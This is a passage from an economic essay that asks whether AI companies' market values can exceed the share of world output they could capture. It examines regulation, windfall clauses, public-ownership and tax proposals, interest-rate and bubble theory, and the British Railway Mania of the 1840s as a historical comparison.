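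Rate regulation can limit value even more. A regulator sets an electricity company's prices so that the company covers its costs and earns an allowed return, s, on its invested capital, B. Its yearly profit is then sB. If B is constant and investors require a return of r, the company is worth sB/r, which equals B when s equals r. By July 2026 AI companies had gained $27 trillion in market value on about $1.8 trillion of investment. If regulators held them to a normal return on that investment, almost all of the gain would disappear, although regulators would probably also count some research spending as capital.

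A limit on returns doesn't guarantee that owners will earn that much. In 1920 Congress set a fair return of roughly 6% for American railways and required any railway that earned more to hand over half of the excess. Most earned less, and Congress repealed the requirement in 1933. Electricity companies did better, partly because regulators protected their local monopolies. AI developers have no such monopoly, and because several of them compete on price, a regulator would have less reason to intervene.

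Break-ups reduce profits only if the pieces compete. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil into 34 companies. These companies had the same shareholders at first and mostly served different regions, and their shares rose sharply over the next year. The 1984 break-up of the Bell telephone system increased competition more. AT&T kept the long-distance business, and its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to just over half by the mid-1990s. But its shareholders also received shares in seven regional companies, which kept their local monopolies.

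Courts may hesitate to break up companies while AI is changing their markets. A federal judge found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search but refused in September 2025 to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines.

### Promises to give profits away

AI firms could also commit in advance to sharing very large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a contract under which a developer would donate part of any profit so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce it. The profit thresholds for donating are shares of world GDP, so they rise as the economy grows.

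| Yearly profit relative to world GDP | In dollars, at 2026 world GDP | Donation from each extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | up to $128 billion | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1 cent |
| 1% to 10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20 cents |
| Above 10% | above $12.8 trillion | 50 cents |

In the proposal's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

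The clause would hardly affect current valuations. Nvidia's operating profit is running at about $310 billion a year, above the first threshold, but Nvidia would owe only about $1.8 billion if it had signed. The donation also depends on how many companies share the profits. One company earning 4.2% of world GDP would owe about 15% of its profit, while ten companies splitting the same amount equally would each owe less than 1% of their profit.

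O'Keefe and colleagues argue that firms can afford to sign early because the windfall is so unlikely. They give a company a 1% chance of the 2060 outcome and put the expected cost today at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Applying their 10% discount rate alone gives a figure closer to $1 billion. The low expected cost also supports their view that directors could legally sign, since American courts judge a corporate donation by what directors could expect when they decided.

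*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models firms racing to develop AI. In many scenarios, firms gained by joining the clause, and they joined more often when the race was more dangerous. They rarely wanted to leave, even after they learned each other's capabilities. A real company could still avoid paying through accounting or contract loopholes, a risk that O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. They also accept that taxation might be better overall, but a clause needs firms' agreement instead of a political majority, and it could send money across borders.

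OpenAI tried a stricter promise in 2019, when it created a profit-making arm. It limited its first investors to 100 times their money, so one who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. It promised that later investors would have lower caps. Anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

OpenAI dropped the cap because it needed money. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, made part of a large investment conditional on a new structure. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated mission as well as profit, and gave investors ordinary shares without a cap. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, with a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. If OpenAI becomes very profitable, the nonprofit will get much less than it would have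 under the old caps. Investors give up little by accepting a voluntary limit while enormous profits seem remote, but they have more reason to demand its removal as those profits become plausible.

### Public ownership

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, but it didn't say who would pay for the fund (The Decoder). In the same document, OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital, including "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

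By June, American officials had begun talks with several AI companies about voluntary transfers of shares. In the Chinese news report *美国政府拟收购AI公司股份并向全民派息*, 董 names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as the main promoter of the idea. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that President Trump told reporters a public "partnership" in AI would be "a beautiful thing". The federal government had already acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

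Altman reportedly wants each leading AI company to give the US government a 5% stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). At recent valuations, that stake would be worth about $43 billion at OpenAI and $110 billion at Anthropic. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026).

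Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill under which the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of half their stock into a sovereign wealth fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. An independent commission would vote the shares. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or about $350 billion, enough for just over $1,000 per American. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public owned part of only the AI business.

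For existing shareholders, losing half the stock is like a 50% tax on everything the company will ever pay out. A future Congress could repeal a yearly tax, but to undo the stock transfer it would have to give the shares back.

The tax applies only once to each share. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, it would extend to any company that reaches $200 million in annual AI sales. The text published by Bernie Sanders's Senate office also covers shares that companies issue later, including those given to employees. In the example of the ten developers, investors would keep $750 million of the $1.5 billion, less than they put in. A developer that needed to keep raising money would also have to keep giving shares to the fund.

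The fund could also struggle to make its yearly payout. If r − g is 5%, the payout would equal all the free cash flow implied by the share price, and many AI firms now spend more than they take in. Unless the companies paid enough in dividends, the fund would have to sell shares. Selling 5% of its holding each year would shrink a 50% stake to about 30% after ten years.

Another objection is that a government that owned shares in AI companies might protect them. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that it would have a reason to make sure the companies never fail. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government to own stakes in them as protection against regulation and Chinese competition. If the government took half the shares and then protected the companies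 so well that their profits doubled, private shareholders would lose nothing and customers would pay for the government's share.

Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, two law professors who developed the idea of a tax paid in shares, respond to some of these concerns. According to TaxProf Blog (2026), they argue that Congress could impose conflict-of-interest rules and that the government would get the shares for free. Sanders's bill also forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, although a later Congress could still rescue the companies with other money.

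### Taxes on profits, use and electricity

Senator Mark Kelly's bill, introduced in September, would tax AI firms' "excess profits", along with AI use and digital advertising, to pay for worker programmes and unemployment benefits. His bill and Sanders's both remain proposals, and Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reported that neither had a co-sponsor at the time.

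Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax tokens at a rate linked to unemployment. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the money would go to housing construction, infrastructure and care. A token tax takes little profit from developers if competition has already pushed prices down to running costs. If a million tokens cost $4 to produce and sell for $4, a $1 tax raises the price to about $5. Customers pay the tax, and developers lose mainly because they sell less.

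Other proposals would affect profits only slightly. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a bill to tax data centres' electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which its sponsor expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. A data centre that used a gigawatt all year would pay about $88 million. If it took in $12 billion, as in the earlier example of scarce power, the tax would be less than 1% of its revenue. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner would stop data centres from deducting the full cost of equipment at once. On the earlier numbers, deducting it at once is worth about $3 per $100 of servers.

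Economists disagree about whether to tax AI separately. Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel, whose views Leddy summarises, think a special AI tax would slow adoption without raising enough money to fix the government's debt problems. They prefer to change how the government taxes capital in general. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, rejects that change too, and disputes the claim that the tax code favours capital over labour.

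### What could protect the profits

Heavy taxes on AI firms may drive some of their business abroad. Leddy quotes the Tax Foundation, a research group that favours low and neutral taxes, as warning that the Wyden and Warner proposals could push data centres overseas. Profits from software can move even more easily, because a company can assign its patents and trained models to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. To prevent such moves, Sanders's bill would keep taxing a company that relocates if its management and control remain in the United States or most of its shareholders stay the same.

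More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15% minimum tax for large multinational companies, which would limit this competition. But in January 2026, American companies won an exemption from its main rules. The US government has also opposed foreign taxes on technology revenue. Canada withdrew its 3% digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

AI firms also lobby for favourable rules. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* lists 2025 spending by Meta, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia that adds up to about $72 million. By comparison, a permanent tax that took 1% of the after-tax profits of the six companies valued earlier would cost their shareholders about $160 billion.

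The companies can use rivalry with China as an argument against taxes, and the rivalry could also lead governments to protect them from competition. A ban on Chinese models, for example, would let American developers charge more wherever those models now hold their prices down. But the rivalry can also lower profits, as when American export controls reduced Nvidia's sales in China.

Pressure to tax AI would probably grow if AI firms began to take in income that now goes to workers. Ramzanali notes that about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, and cites a poll in which 64% of voters in closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. If wages were taxed at 25% and profits at 10%, the government would lose $150 billion a year for every $1 trillion that moved from wages to profits.

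If AI firms kept a tenth of the world's wages as free cash flow, $7.7 trillion a year, they would still be worth $77 trillion under a permanent 50% tax, assuming an r − g of 5%. That is nearly five times the six companies' current value. Someone who expects profits that large could also expect heavy taxes and still think today's prices are low, but not if they expect governments to regulate AI firms like electricity companies.

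## Can share prices exceed what captured output would justify?

Even if investors knew what share of output AI firms would keep after competition and taxes, they could disagree about what the firms were worth, because the ratio θ/(r − g) also depends on the gap between the discount rate r and the growth rate g. AI could change both rates. A price that looks too high for the expected share of output may therefore reflect a narrower gap, or investors may have overvalued the firms.

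### Faster growth and the discount rate

Economists often relate interest rates to growth with the formula

r = ρ + γg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and both r and g exclude inflation. Impatience, ρ, is the return people would want for waiting a year even if they expected to be no richer, and γ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth 1/2^γ as much to them, which is half if γ is 1 and a quarter if γ is 2. People who expect to be much richer later therefore want to spend more and save less now, and interest rates rise until enough of them will lend.

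If AI firms' cash flow grows at the same rate as consumption, subtracting g from both sides gives

r − g = ρ + (γ − 1)g

so the effect of growth on value depends on whether γ is above or below 1. The table uses a ρ of 1% and shows what a dollar of next year's cash flow is worth.

| γ | r − g at 2% growth | Value of a dollar of cash flow | r − g at 10% growth | Value of a dollar of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
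| 0.5 | 0% | no finite value | −4% | no finite value |
| 1 | 1% | $100 | 1% | $100 |
| 2 | 3% | $33 | 11% | $9 |
| 4 | 7% | $14 | 31% | $3 |

With γ at 2, permanently faster growth cuts the firms' value relative to GDP by almost three quarters. The firms would have to capture 3.7 times as large a share of output to keep the same ratio. If growth instead rises to 10% for only ten years and then returns to 2%, output ends up more than twice as large as it would have been, but today's ratio still falls by more than 40%.

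The first row has no finite values because the formula leaves out risk. Investors want a higher return on shares than on safe loans. If they want five extra percentage points and γ is 0.5, r − g is 5% at 2% growth and 1% at 10% growth. The value of a dollar of cash flow then rises from $20 to $100. Anyone who expects AI to speed up growth therefore needs to know γ to judge whether faster growth makes today's prices look high or low.

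### What interest rates show about AI

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use the formula to look for signs that investors expect AI to transform the economy. With γ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 30% a year would push the real interest rate to 31%. Fear that AI might kill everyone would also raise rates, because people who may not live to spend their savings save less. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either such AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

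To test the link, Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth in many countries. When forecasters raised their estimate of long-run growth by one percentage point, interest rates rose by about half a point on average. If this measures γ, then γ is 0.5, as in the last example, and faster growth would raise share values. But they put little weight on the exact number. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in interest rates, and the forecasts never changed by anywhere near eight points.

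Other evidence suggests the opposite. Chow and colleagues cite a study of mortgage borrowers that implies a γ of 10, at which faster growth would make share prices fall sharply. (Their draft reverses the general condition, but this example is correct.) They consider share prices a poor guide to what investors expect from AI, partly because faster growth could lower them and partly because the profits may go to private companies, governments or nobody.

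The formula also assumes that people value an extra dollar less as they get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues themselves cite work by Trammell showing that new products could keep an extra dollar valuable no matter how rich people become. In Trammell's example, a Mongolian economist would not have saved much for a future that offered only more yogurt, but might have saved for one with aeroplanes and antibiotics. In that case growth could rise without raising r, and the ceiling on AI valuations would be much higher.

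Bond prices since 2022 don't fit the simple account. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, to expect general AI sooner.

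Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", reach a compatible result using a different method. They estimate that the natural rate, the real interest rate expected once temporary disturbances pass, has risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. But it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day periods around AI releases. News about government budgets accounts for about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Their data end in 2025 and so don't cover the further rise in rates during 2026.

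If the simple formula were right, each release would have lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the drop in expected growth adds up to about 1.5 points. Andrews and Farboodi find this surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. One is that AI could make the country richer but make the people who hold safe bonds poorer, which would lead them to save more.

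In a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Those changes alone would raise share prices, but the equity premium, the extra return investors demand for holding shares, also rises, from 6% to more than 20%. If AI firms' cash flow grew with the economy, the gap between the return investors require on their shares and the growth of that cash flow (r − g) would be at least 9%, compared with 5% before if the safe rate started at 1%. A fall in bond yields therefore doesn't show that the ceiling on share values has risen.

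Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent movement in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares around the same releases. They could have missed a moderate effect, because share prices are noisy and 30 releases is a small sample.

### Why uncertainty raises value

Uncertainty about a company's growth can make its shares more valuable even if the average forecast stays the same. Suppose the discount rate, r, is 10%. If cash flow is certain to grow 5% a year forever, the shares are worth $20 per dollar of next year's cash flow. If growth is equally likely to be 3% or 7%, they are worth $14.30 per dollar at the lower rate and $33.30 at the higher one. The average is $23.80, or 19% more, because compounding makes the gain from faster growth larger than the loss from slower growth.

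In *Was there a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s?*, Pástor and Veronesi (2006) used this effect to reconsider the technology share prices of that period. They calculated how uncertain investors would have had to be about future profitability to justify prices at the peak. They found that level of uncertainty plausible because it would also explain why the prices swung so much. Because the calculation starts from the price, it can't show that the price was right, but the match with the size of the swings is a useful check.

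Pástor and Veronesi also found that uncertainty matters most when the equity premium is low. In the example, raising r to 15% reduces the benefit of uncertainty from 19% to 4%, while lowering r to 8% increases the benefit to 80%. Shares that get much of their value from uncertainty are therefore unusually sensitive to the discount rate. If r rises from 8% to 10%, the company with certain growth loses 40% of its value and the one with uncertain growth loses 60%.

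Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies the same research to AI and predicts that the valuation ratios of AI shares will fall as the technology's importance becomes clearer. If investors learned that growth would be exactly 5%, the company in the example would lose 16% of its value, even though the average forecast was already 5%. A fall in price therefore doesn't by itself prove the earlier price was a mistake.

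How far this effect can raise the ceiling depends on what investors are uncertain about. Uncertainty about the captured share adds nothing, because value rises in proportion to θ. An even chance of capturing 0% or 2% of GDP is worth the same as a certain 1%, if the risk doesn't change r. Uncertainty about growth does add value, but no company can outgrow the economy forever, and limiting its eventual size removes the best outcomes, which account for most of the added value.

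A company with $10 billion of free cash flow would have $289 billion after ten years of growth at 40% a year. If growth were equally likely to be 20% or 60%, it would have either $62 billion or $1.1 trillion, an average of $581 billion. But if competition or regulation limited its free cash flow to 0.3% of world GDP, or about $570 billion in 2036, the average would fall to $316 billion. Uncertainty about growth would then add $27 billion to the average instead of $292 billion.

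### AI shares as insurance

People who fear losing their income to AI have a reason to buy AI shares even if they expect a poor return, because the shares would pay most if AI took over their work. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though they lose money on it on average.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) turns this into a model of share prices. Andrew Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, and he had AI agents write most of the paper from an outline. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden advance in AI. In the main example, the advance raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, so they consume 25% less than before. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Total dividends also rise by 50%, so a holder of AI shares receives 3.2 times as much in dividends as before.

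AI shares pay out when households need the money most. With risk aversion (γ) of 4, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to households after a loss that cuts their consumption by 25% (1/0.75⁴ ≈ 3.2). Households therefore bid up AI shares in advance.

| Yearly chance of the advance | Price of AI shares per dollar of dividends | Price of other shares per dollar of dividends |
|---|---|---|
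| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1% | $26.50 | $13.30 |

Households in the model can't buy enough protection, because much of the AI industry belongs to founders and early investors or consists of companies that don't exist yet. If households could buy those stakes and avoid the loss, Chen's formula would put both kinds of share at about $9. So almost all of the price difference comes from the demand for insurance. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 let the public buy its shares for the first time, which by this reasoning should have made other AI shares slightly less valuable as insurance.

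A 1% yearly chance of such an advance roughly doubles the price of AI shares relative to other shares. The same captured share of output would then support about twice the market value, with buyers rationally accepting a lower return.

The demand for AI shares as insurance has limits. If a fifth of these advances killed everyone, the price of AI shares, given a 1% yearly chance of an advance, would fall from $26.50 to $20.50, because nobody would be left to collect the insurance in those cases. In a more extreme version of the model, output rises tenfold, households' consumption halves, and the formula gives no finite price for AI shares. The formula can't predict prices in that case, because households can't spend more on insurance than they own.

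Government support would also reduce the need for insurance. In the extreme version, a 30% tax on the owners of AI, paid out to households, would leave households with 3.5 times their original consumption even if the government wasted 27% of the money. Investors who expected such a tax would value AI shares less, both because they would lose some of the profits and because they would need less protection.

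The argument depends on how an AI breakthrough would affect the investors who set the price. If it would make the typical investor poorer, AI shares are insurance, and r is low. If that investor would be richer, the shares pay off when extra money matters least, so r is high. Workers with the most to lose often have little to invest, while wealthy investors may expect to gain from AI. That makes the large effects in Chen's table hard to believe for the market as a whole, although many well-paid professionals own shares and have reason to worry about their jobs.

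Capital might also be worth more to its owners than its ordinary profits suggest. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca assumes that each household's share of the income from automated labour will depend on its wealth when advanced AI arrives. Households therefore compete to save beforehand, and they accept a lower return from machines because owning them also brings a claim on that later income. One-year interest rates nevertheless rise to between 10% and 16%, because no household wants to lend to a rival, so investors would also discount distant profits heavily.

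### When investors price every company as a winner

Prices can also be too high because investors are wrong. Cornell and Damodaran's "The Big Market Delusion" explains how a group of companies can become overpriced without any single price looking absurd.

Suppose one AI developer will dominate the industry, and the winner would be worth $5 trillion today if everyone knew which one it was. Five developers compete, and each one's shareholders think their company has a 40% chance of winning, so they value it at $2 trillion. Although each valuation looks cautious next to the $5 trillion prize, the five companies together are valued at $10 trillion, twice what the winner would be worth, because the shareholders' estimates of their chances add up to 200%.

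Cornell and Damodaran blame overpricing on overconfidence, which founding or financing a company tends to require. Damodaran says in Excess Returns' *You Won't Pick the Next Amazon*, "You have to be overconfident to be an entrepreneur." He adds that regret makes the overpricing worse, because investors convince themselves that they would have recognised Amazon in 1999 and then overpay for fear of missing the next one.

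Sceptics do little to correct the prices. An investor who thinks a company is overpriced usually doesn't buy it, so its owners are the people who think most highly of it. Betting against a listed company by borrowing its shares and selling them is expensive and risky, and betting against a private company such as OpenAI is close to impossible.

The delusion limits Furman's argument about AI that a small chance of enormous profits can justify a high price. A 5% chance of dominating the industry may well justify a large valuation for one company, but at most twenty companies can each have that chance.

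World output is too high a limit to reveal this kind of error. The five developers' combined $10 trillion valuation is twice what their industry can support, yet at an r − g of 5% it requires free cash flow of only about 0.4% of world GDP. The likely size of the market they share is a tighter limit, as it was for online advertising in 2015. Cornell and Damodaran examined e-commerce, online advertising and cannabis, and expect a correction in any market overpriced in this way. Damodaran says in Top Traders Unplugged's *We’re Not Asking the Right Questions on AI* that the delusion ends when "the numbers start to roll in". Investors who buy in before then could lose money on every AI company they own, even if they are right that AI will change the economy.

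### Can a bubble last if everyone is rational?

Some investors may know that a share costs more than its future cash payments are worth and buy it anyway, because they expect to sell it for even more. Tirole (1985), in *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations*, works out when that can be reasonable. In his model, people work when young, save for old age, and then sell their assets to the next generation. They can save by owning productive capital or by holding a piece of paper that never pays anything, so any price above zero for the paper is a bubble.

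Nobody would hold the paper unless it earned as much as other investments, a return of r. It pays no income, so its whole return has to come from a rising price, which means the bubble must grow at the rate r. Savings grow from one generation to the next only as fast as the economy, at the rate g. If r is greater than g, the bubble eventually costs more than the young can afford. The last buyers would have nobody to sell to, so they wouldn't buy, and neither would anyone who foresaw this.

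Suppose AI shares contain a $5 trillion bubble, equal to 3.9% of world GDP, which grows at r = 9% a year while world output grows at g = 4%. The bubble would equal a year's world output after 69 years. If it also had a 10% chance of bursting each year, it would have to grow by 21% in every year it survived to compensate buyers for that risk, and would equal a year's world output after about 21 years.

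This result means that output sets a firm ceiling even on a price that has nothing to do with cash flow. In practice, the ceiling depends on investors thinking very far ahead. Few consider who will buy their shares in 69 years, and a bubble can grow for a long time before it reaches any physical limit.

If the rate of return (r) is below the economy's growth rate (g), a bubble can last, up to a maximum size. Below that maximum, it grows in dollars but shrinks relative to the economy. At the maximum, it grows as fast as the economy, and r rises until it equals g. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.02% in early December 2026, above the 4% growth in world output assumed in the earlier valuations. So r does not seem to be below g, even for safe assets.

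Lower interest rates wouldn't easily support the argument that AI shares can sustain a bubble. If the interest rate is below the economy's growth rate, companies that capture a constant share of output have no finite value, because their cash flow grows faster than investors discount it. There is then no justified value for a bubble to exceed. A lasting bubble on shares that pay dividends requires those dividends to grow more slowly than the economy, so the captured share of output must shrink towards zero.

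Tirole claimed that in some economies of this kind a bubble is the only possible outcome. Pham and Toda (2025), in *Comment on 'Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations'*, found a counterexample in which the economy starts with so little capital that capital per person keeps shrinking and no bubble forms. They showed that the claim holds if the economy starts with enough capital and the dividends are small. Their correction does not affect Tirole's better-known result about assets that pay no dividends.

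Later work connects such bubbles to technological change. Hirano and Toda (2023), in *Bubble Economics*, argue that bubbles on shares, houses and land arise when different parts of the economy grow at different rates. *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (2025) describes a bubble on the shares of innovative companies that lasts while a new technology reshapes the economy and disappears once growth is balanced again. Of the rational bubbles, this one most resembles an AI boom. However, *Rational Asset Pricing Bubbles* (1997) concludes that the conditions for bubbles among rational investors are relatively fragile. Overconfidence therefore seems a likelier cause of any excess in AI prices.

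Bubbles can also change how much the economy produces. In Tirole's model, people who buy the bubble asset invest less in productive capital. *Asset Bubbles and Endogenous Growth* finds that this slows growth and leaves every later generation worse off. But high share prices can help companies raise money to build things. Cornell and Damodaran, quoted by Fortune (2024), consider bubbles "not necessarily a negative".

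Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes how overpricing could raise the share prices that captured output would justify. Optimistic share prices encourage companies to build more AI capital, which at first pushes interest rates up. As the capital accumulates, more income goes to wealthy owners who save much of it, which eventually brings interest rates down. If the optimism lasts until enough capital has accumulated, the economy settles at higher output, higher wages and lower interest rates.

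Caballero finds that if prices fall too early, the economy returns to where it began. If they fall later, the data centres and other equipment remain in use and continue to raise output. Shareholders who bought at the highest prices lose money in both cases.

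## What happened to valuations in earlier technology booms?

During the Railway Mania of the 1840s, British investors paid for a railway network that served the country for more than a century, but most of them lost money. Between 1845 and 1850 they invested about £158 million, more than a quarter of a year's GDP. Spending peaked in 1847 at 7.3% of GDP, about four times the share that Goldman Sachs forecasts for American AI investment in 2026.

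### What railway investors expected

Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, estimates that investors were implicitly counting on railway revenue to rise from £6 million in 1845 to £60 million by 1850 or 1852. Hardly anyone stated that figure at the time, but it follows from their other claims. Supporters of the boom expected the country to spend roughly £400 million on railways within a few years, and shareholders hoped for dividends of 10%, or £40 million a year. If running costs took a third of revenue, as promoters assumed, revenue had to reach £60 million. That was equal to 11% of GDP in 1845 and was more than the government collected in taxes.

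Revenue in 1852 was £15 million, or 2.6% of GDP. It had grown by about 14% a year since 1845, which is fast for an established industry, but the expected path required at least 39%.

Investors hadn't spent the full £400 million by then, so a fairer test is the return on what they did spend. By the end of 1850 they had put £246 million into railways, and revenue that year was £12.7 million. Running costs had taken about 42% of revenue before the boom. If that share was the same in 1850, the companies earned about 3% on their capital, no more than a British government bond paid.

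The new lines did worse than the average. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, compares what promoters promised with what they delivered. Promoters promised to build for about £20,000 a mile and take in £2,000 a mile each year, a return of 6.7% after running costs of a third of revenue. Construction cost 50% to 100% more than promised, and revenue was mostly between £1,000 and £1,500 a mile. With running costs at 42% of revenue, the return was between 1.5% and 2.9%.

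Many people blamed the poor returns on fraud, especially after George Hudson, the most powerful man in the railway industry, turned out to have falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. Odlyzko finds that false accounts hid the poor returns for a while but did not cause them. Profits also collapsed at honest, well-run companies, because they too had built or bought unprofitable lines.

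### The fall in railway shares

British railway share prices peaked in August 1845 and then fell by about two thirds. The share index in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) fell from 1,984 at the peak to 673 in April 1850. Charlotte Brontë owned shares in one of George Hudson's railway companies. Their price had risen from £50 to £120, but by late 1849 it was £20.

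Railway shares were worth less relative to the economy than AI shares are now. At the peak, established companies sold for roughly 1.6 times what investors had paid in. Applying that ratio to all the money invested in the industry, including loans, gives a total value of £145 million, or 27% of GDP, though the true figure was probably lower. *Before the Cult of Equity* (Campbell, Grossman and Turner, 2019) values its sample of railways, which includes some foreign lines, at £87 million in 1849, compared with £140 million paid in.

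The same data imply that railway shares stayed low for decades and were still slightly below their 1845 peak in 1909. They needed to reach about 2.8 times their 1849 price to regain that peak, and by 1909 they had reached about 2.7 times. Dividends helped investors recover their losses sooner. British shares as a whole returned 8.2% a year in the 1850s, including dividends, and if the established railways did as well, someone who bought them at the peak broke even around 1858.

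British railways did not become very profitable even after the industry matured. *How Good Was The Profitability Of British Railways, 1870-1912?* (Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts, 2009) finds that fifteen major companies earned 5.1% on their capital in 1872, 4.3% in 1893 and 4.5% in 1910. After the mid-1870s, these returns were generally lower than investors required.

### Could railway investors have known?

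Beginners were not the main losers. Campbell and Turner examined Parliament's lists of people who subscribed for shares in new railway lines. Women and clergymen, the supposed victims of the boom, supplied 1.2% of the capital, while merchants supplied 31%. The richest 1% of subscribers supplied nearly a third. About a quarter of members of Parliament subscribed.

Odlyzko nevertheless thinks anyone who read a newspaper and could do basic arithmetic could have predicted the crash. Railway companies employed "traffic takers", who counted the passengers and goods already moving by road and canal and estimated how many would switch to rail. They usually assumed that a railway would carry twice as many passengers as the coaches had.

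These forecasts had worked well in a smaller railway boom in the 1830s. On six prominent lines, revenue in 1843 was 80% of the estimate made in 1836, and it came closer over the next two years. But the lines had cost twice as much as planned, so they earned 4.5% instead of the promised 10.3%. By 1845 most investors wrongly believed that traffic had beaten every forecast. The published dividends were far too low for that to be true.

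The experience of the 1830s also gave investors a reason to ignore *The Times* and *The Economist* when they attacked the larger boom. Share prices had crashed in 1837 and critics had declared railways a failure, but within a few years the new lines were paying well enough that most people thought the critics had been wrong.

*Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell 2012) judges the investors less harshly. It compares the share prices of established railways with those of 22 other large companies in each of 417 weeks. Judged by current dividends alone, railways look overpriced in 80 of those weeks. The overpricing disappears after accounting for dividend growth over the following two years, but reappears in 41 weeks when growth up to six years ahead is included. Investors predicted dividend growth well for the next two years but poorly beyond that.

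The established companies' dividends rose from 4.4% of paid-in capital in 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847, then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850. A buyer in 1845 who expected higher dividends was right for two years. But most of a share's value depends on dividends in later years, so accurate short-term forecasts didn't prevent large losses. This is an example of what Goldman's analysts call the fallacy of extrapolation.

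Another possible defence is that the risk changed. When a new technology is small, its failure would hurt only its own investors, but once the whole economy depends on it, investors can't avoid the risk by holding other shares. They then demand a higher return, so prices fall even if nobody made a mistake. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, tested this explanation on daily railway prices and found little evidence for it.

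### Who gained from the railways

The enthusiasts of 1845 were right about how important railways would be, but they expected the growth decades too soon. They predicted a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, and Britain had 24,000 miles in the early 1920s. Railway revenue reached 6% of GDP in 1905, which would have satisfied most investors if it had come in 1850. But at a discount rate of 5%, a pound received 50 years late is worth only 9 pence.

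Passengers and businesses received most of the benefit of the railways. Mitchell and colleagues cite an estimate by the historian Gary Hawke that railway investment between 1830 and 1870 earned society 15% to 20% a year, counting the owners' profits and the users' savings. If owners earned about 5%, they kept between a quarter and a third of the total return. Almost all of that was the normal return on their capital, which left close to nothing to justify a price above what they had invested.

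*Time is money* (Leunig 2006) estimates that by 1912 faster and cheaper travel gave passengers in England and Wales a consumer surplus worth 6% of national income. That is about as much as railways had charged for carrying all passengers and freight a few years earlier.

Overbuilding helped users. Robert Miller, comparing railways with the internet, argues that misdirected investment produced denser networks, more competition and lower prices (described in Institute of Economic Affairs, 2016). Landowners and lawyers also did well, because each railway company had to buy its route and get it through Parliament, and they were paid whether or not the line made money.

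### Radio, electricity and cars in the 1920s

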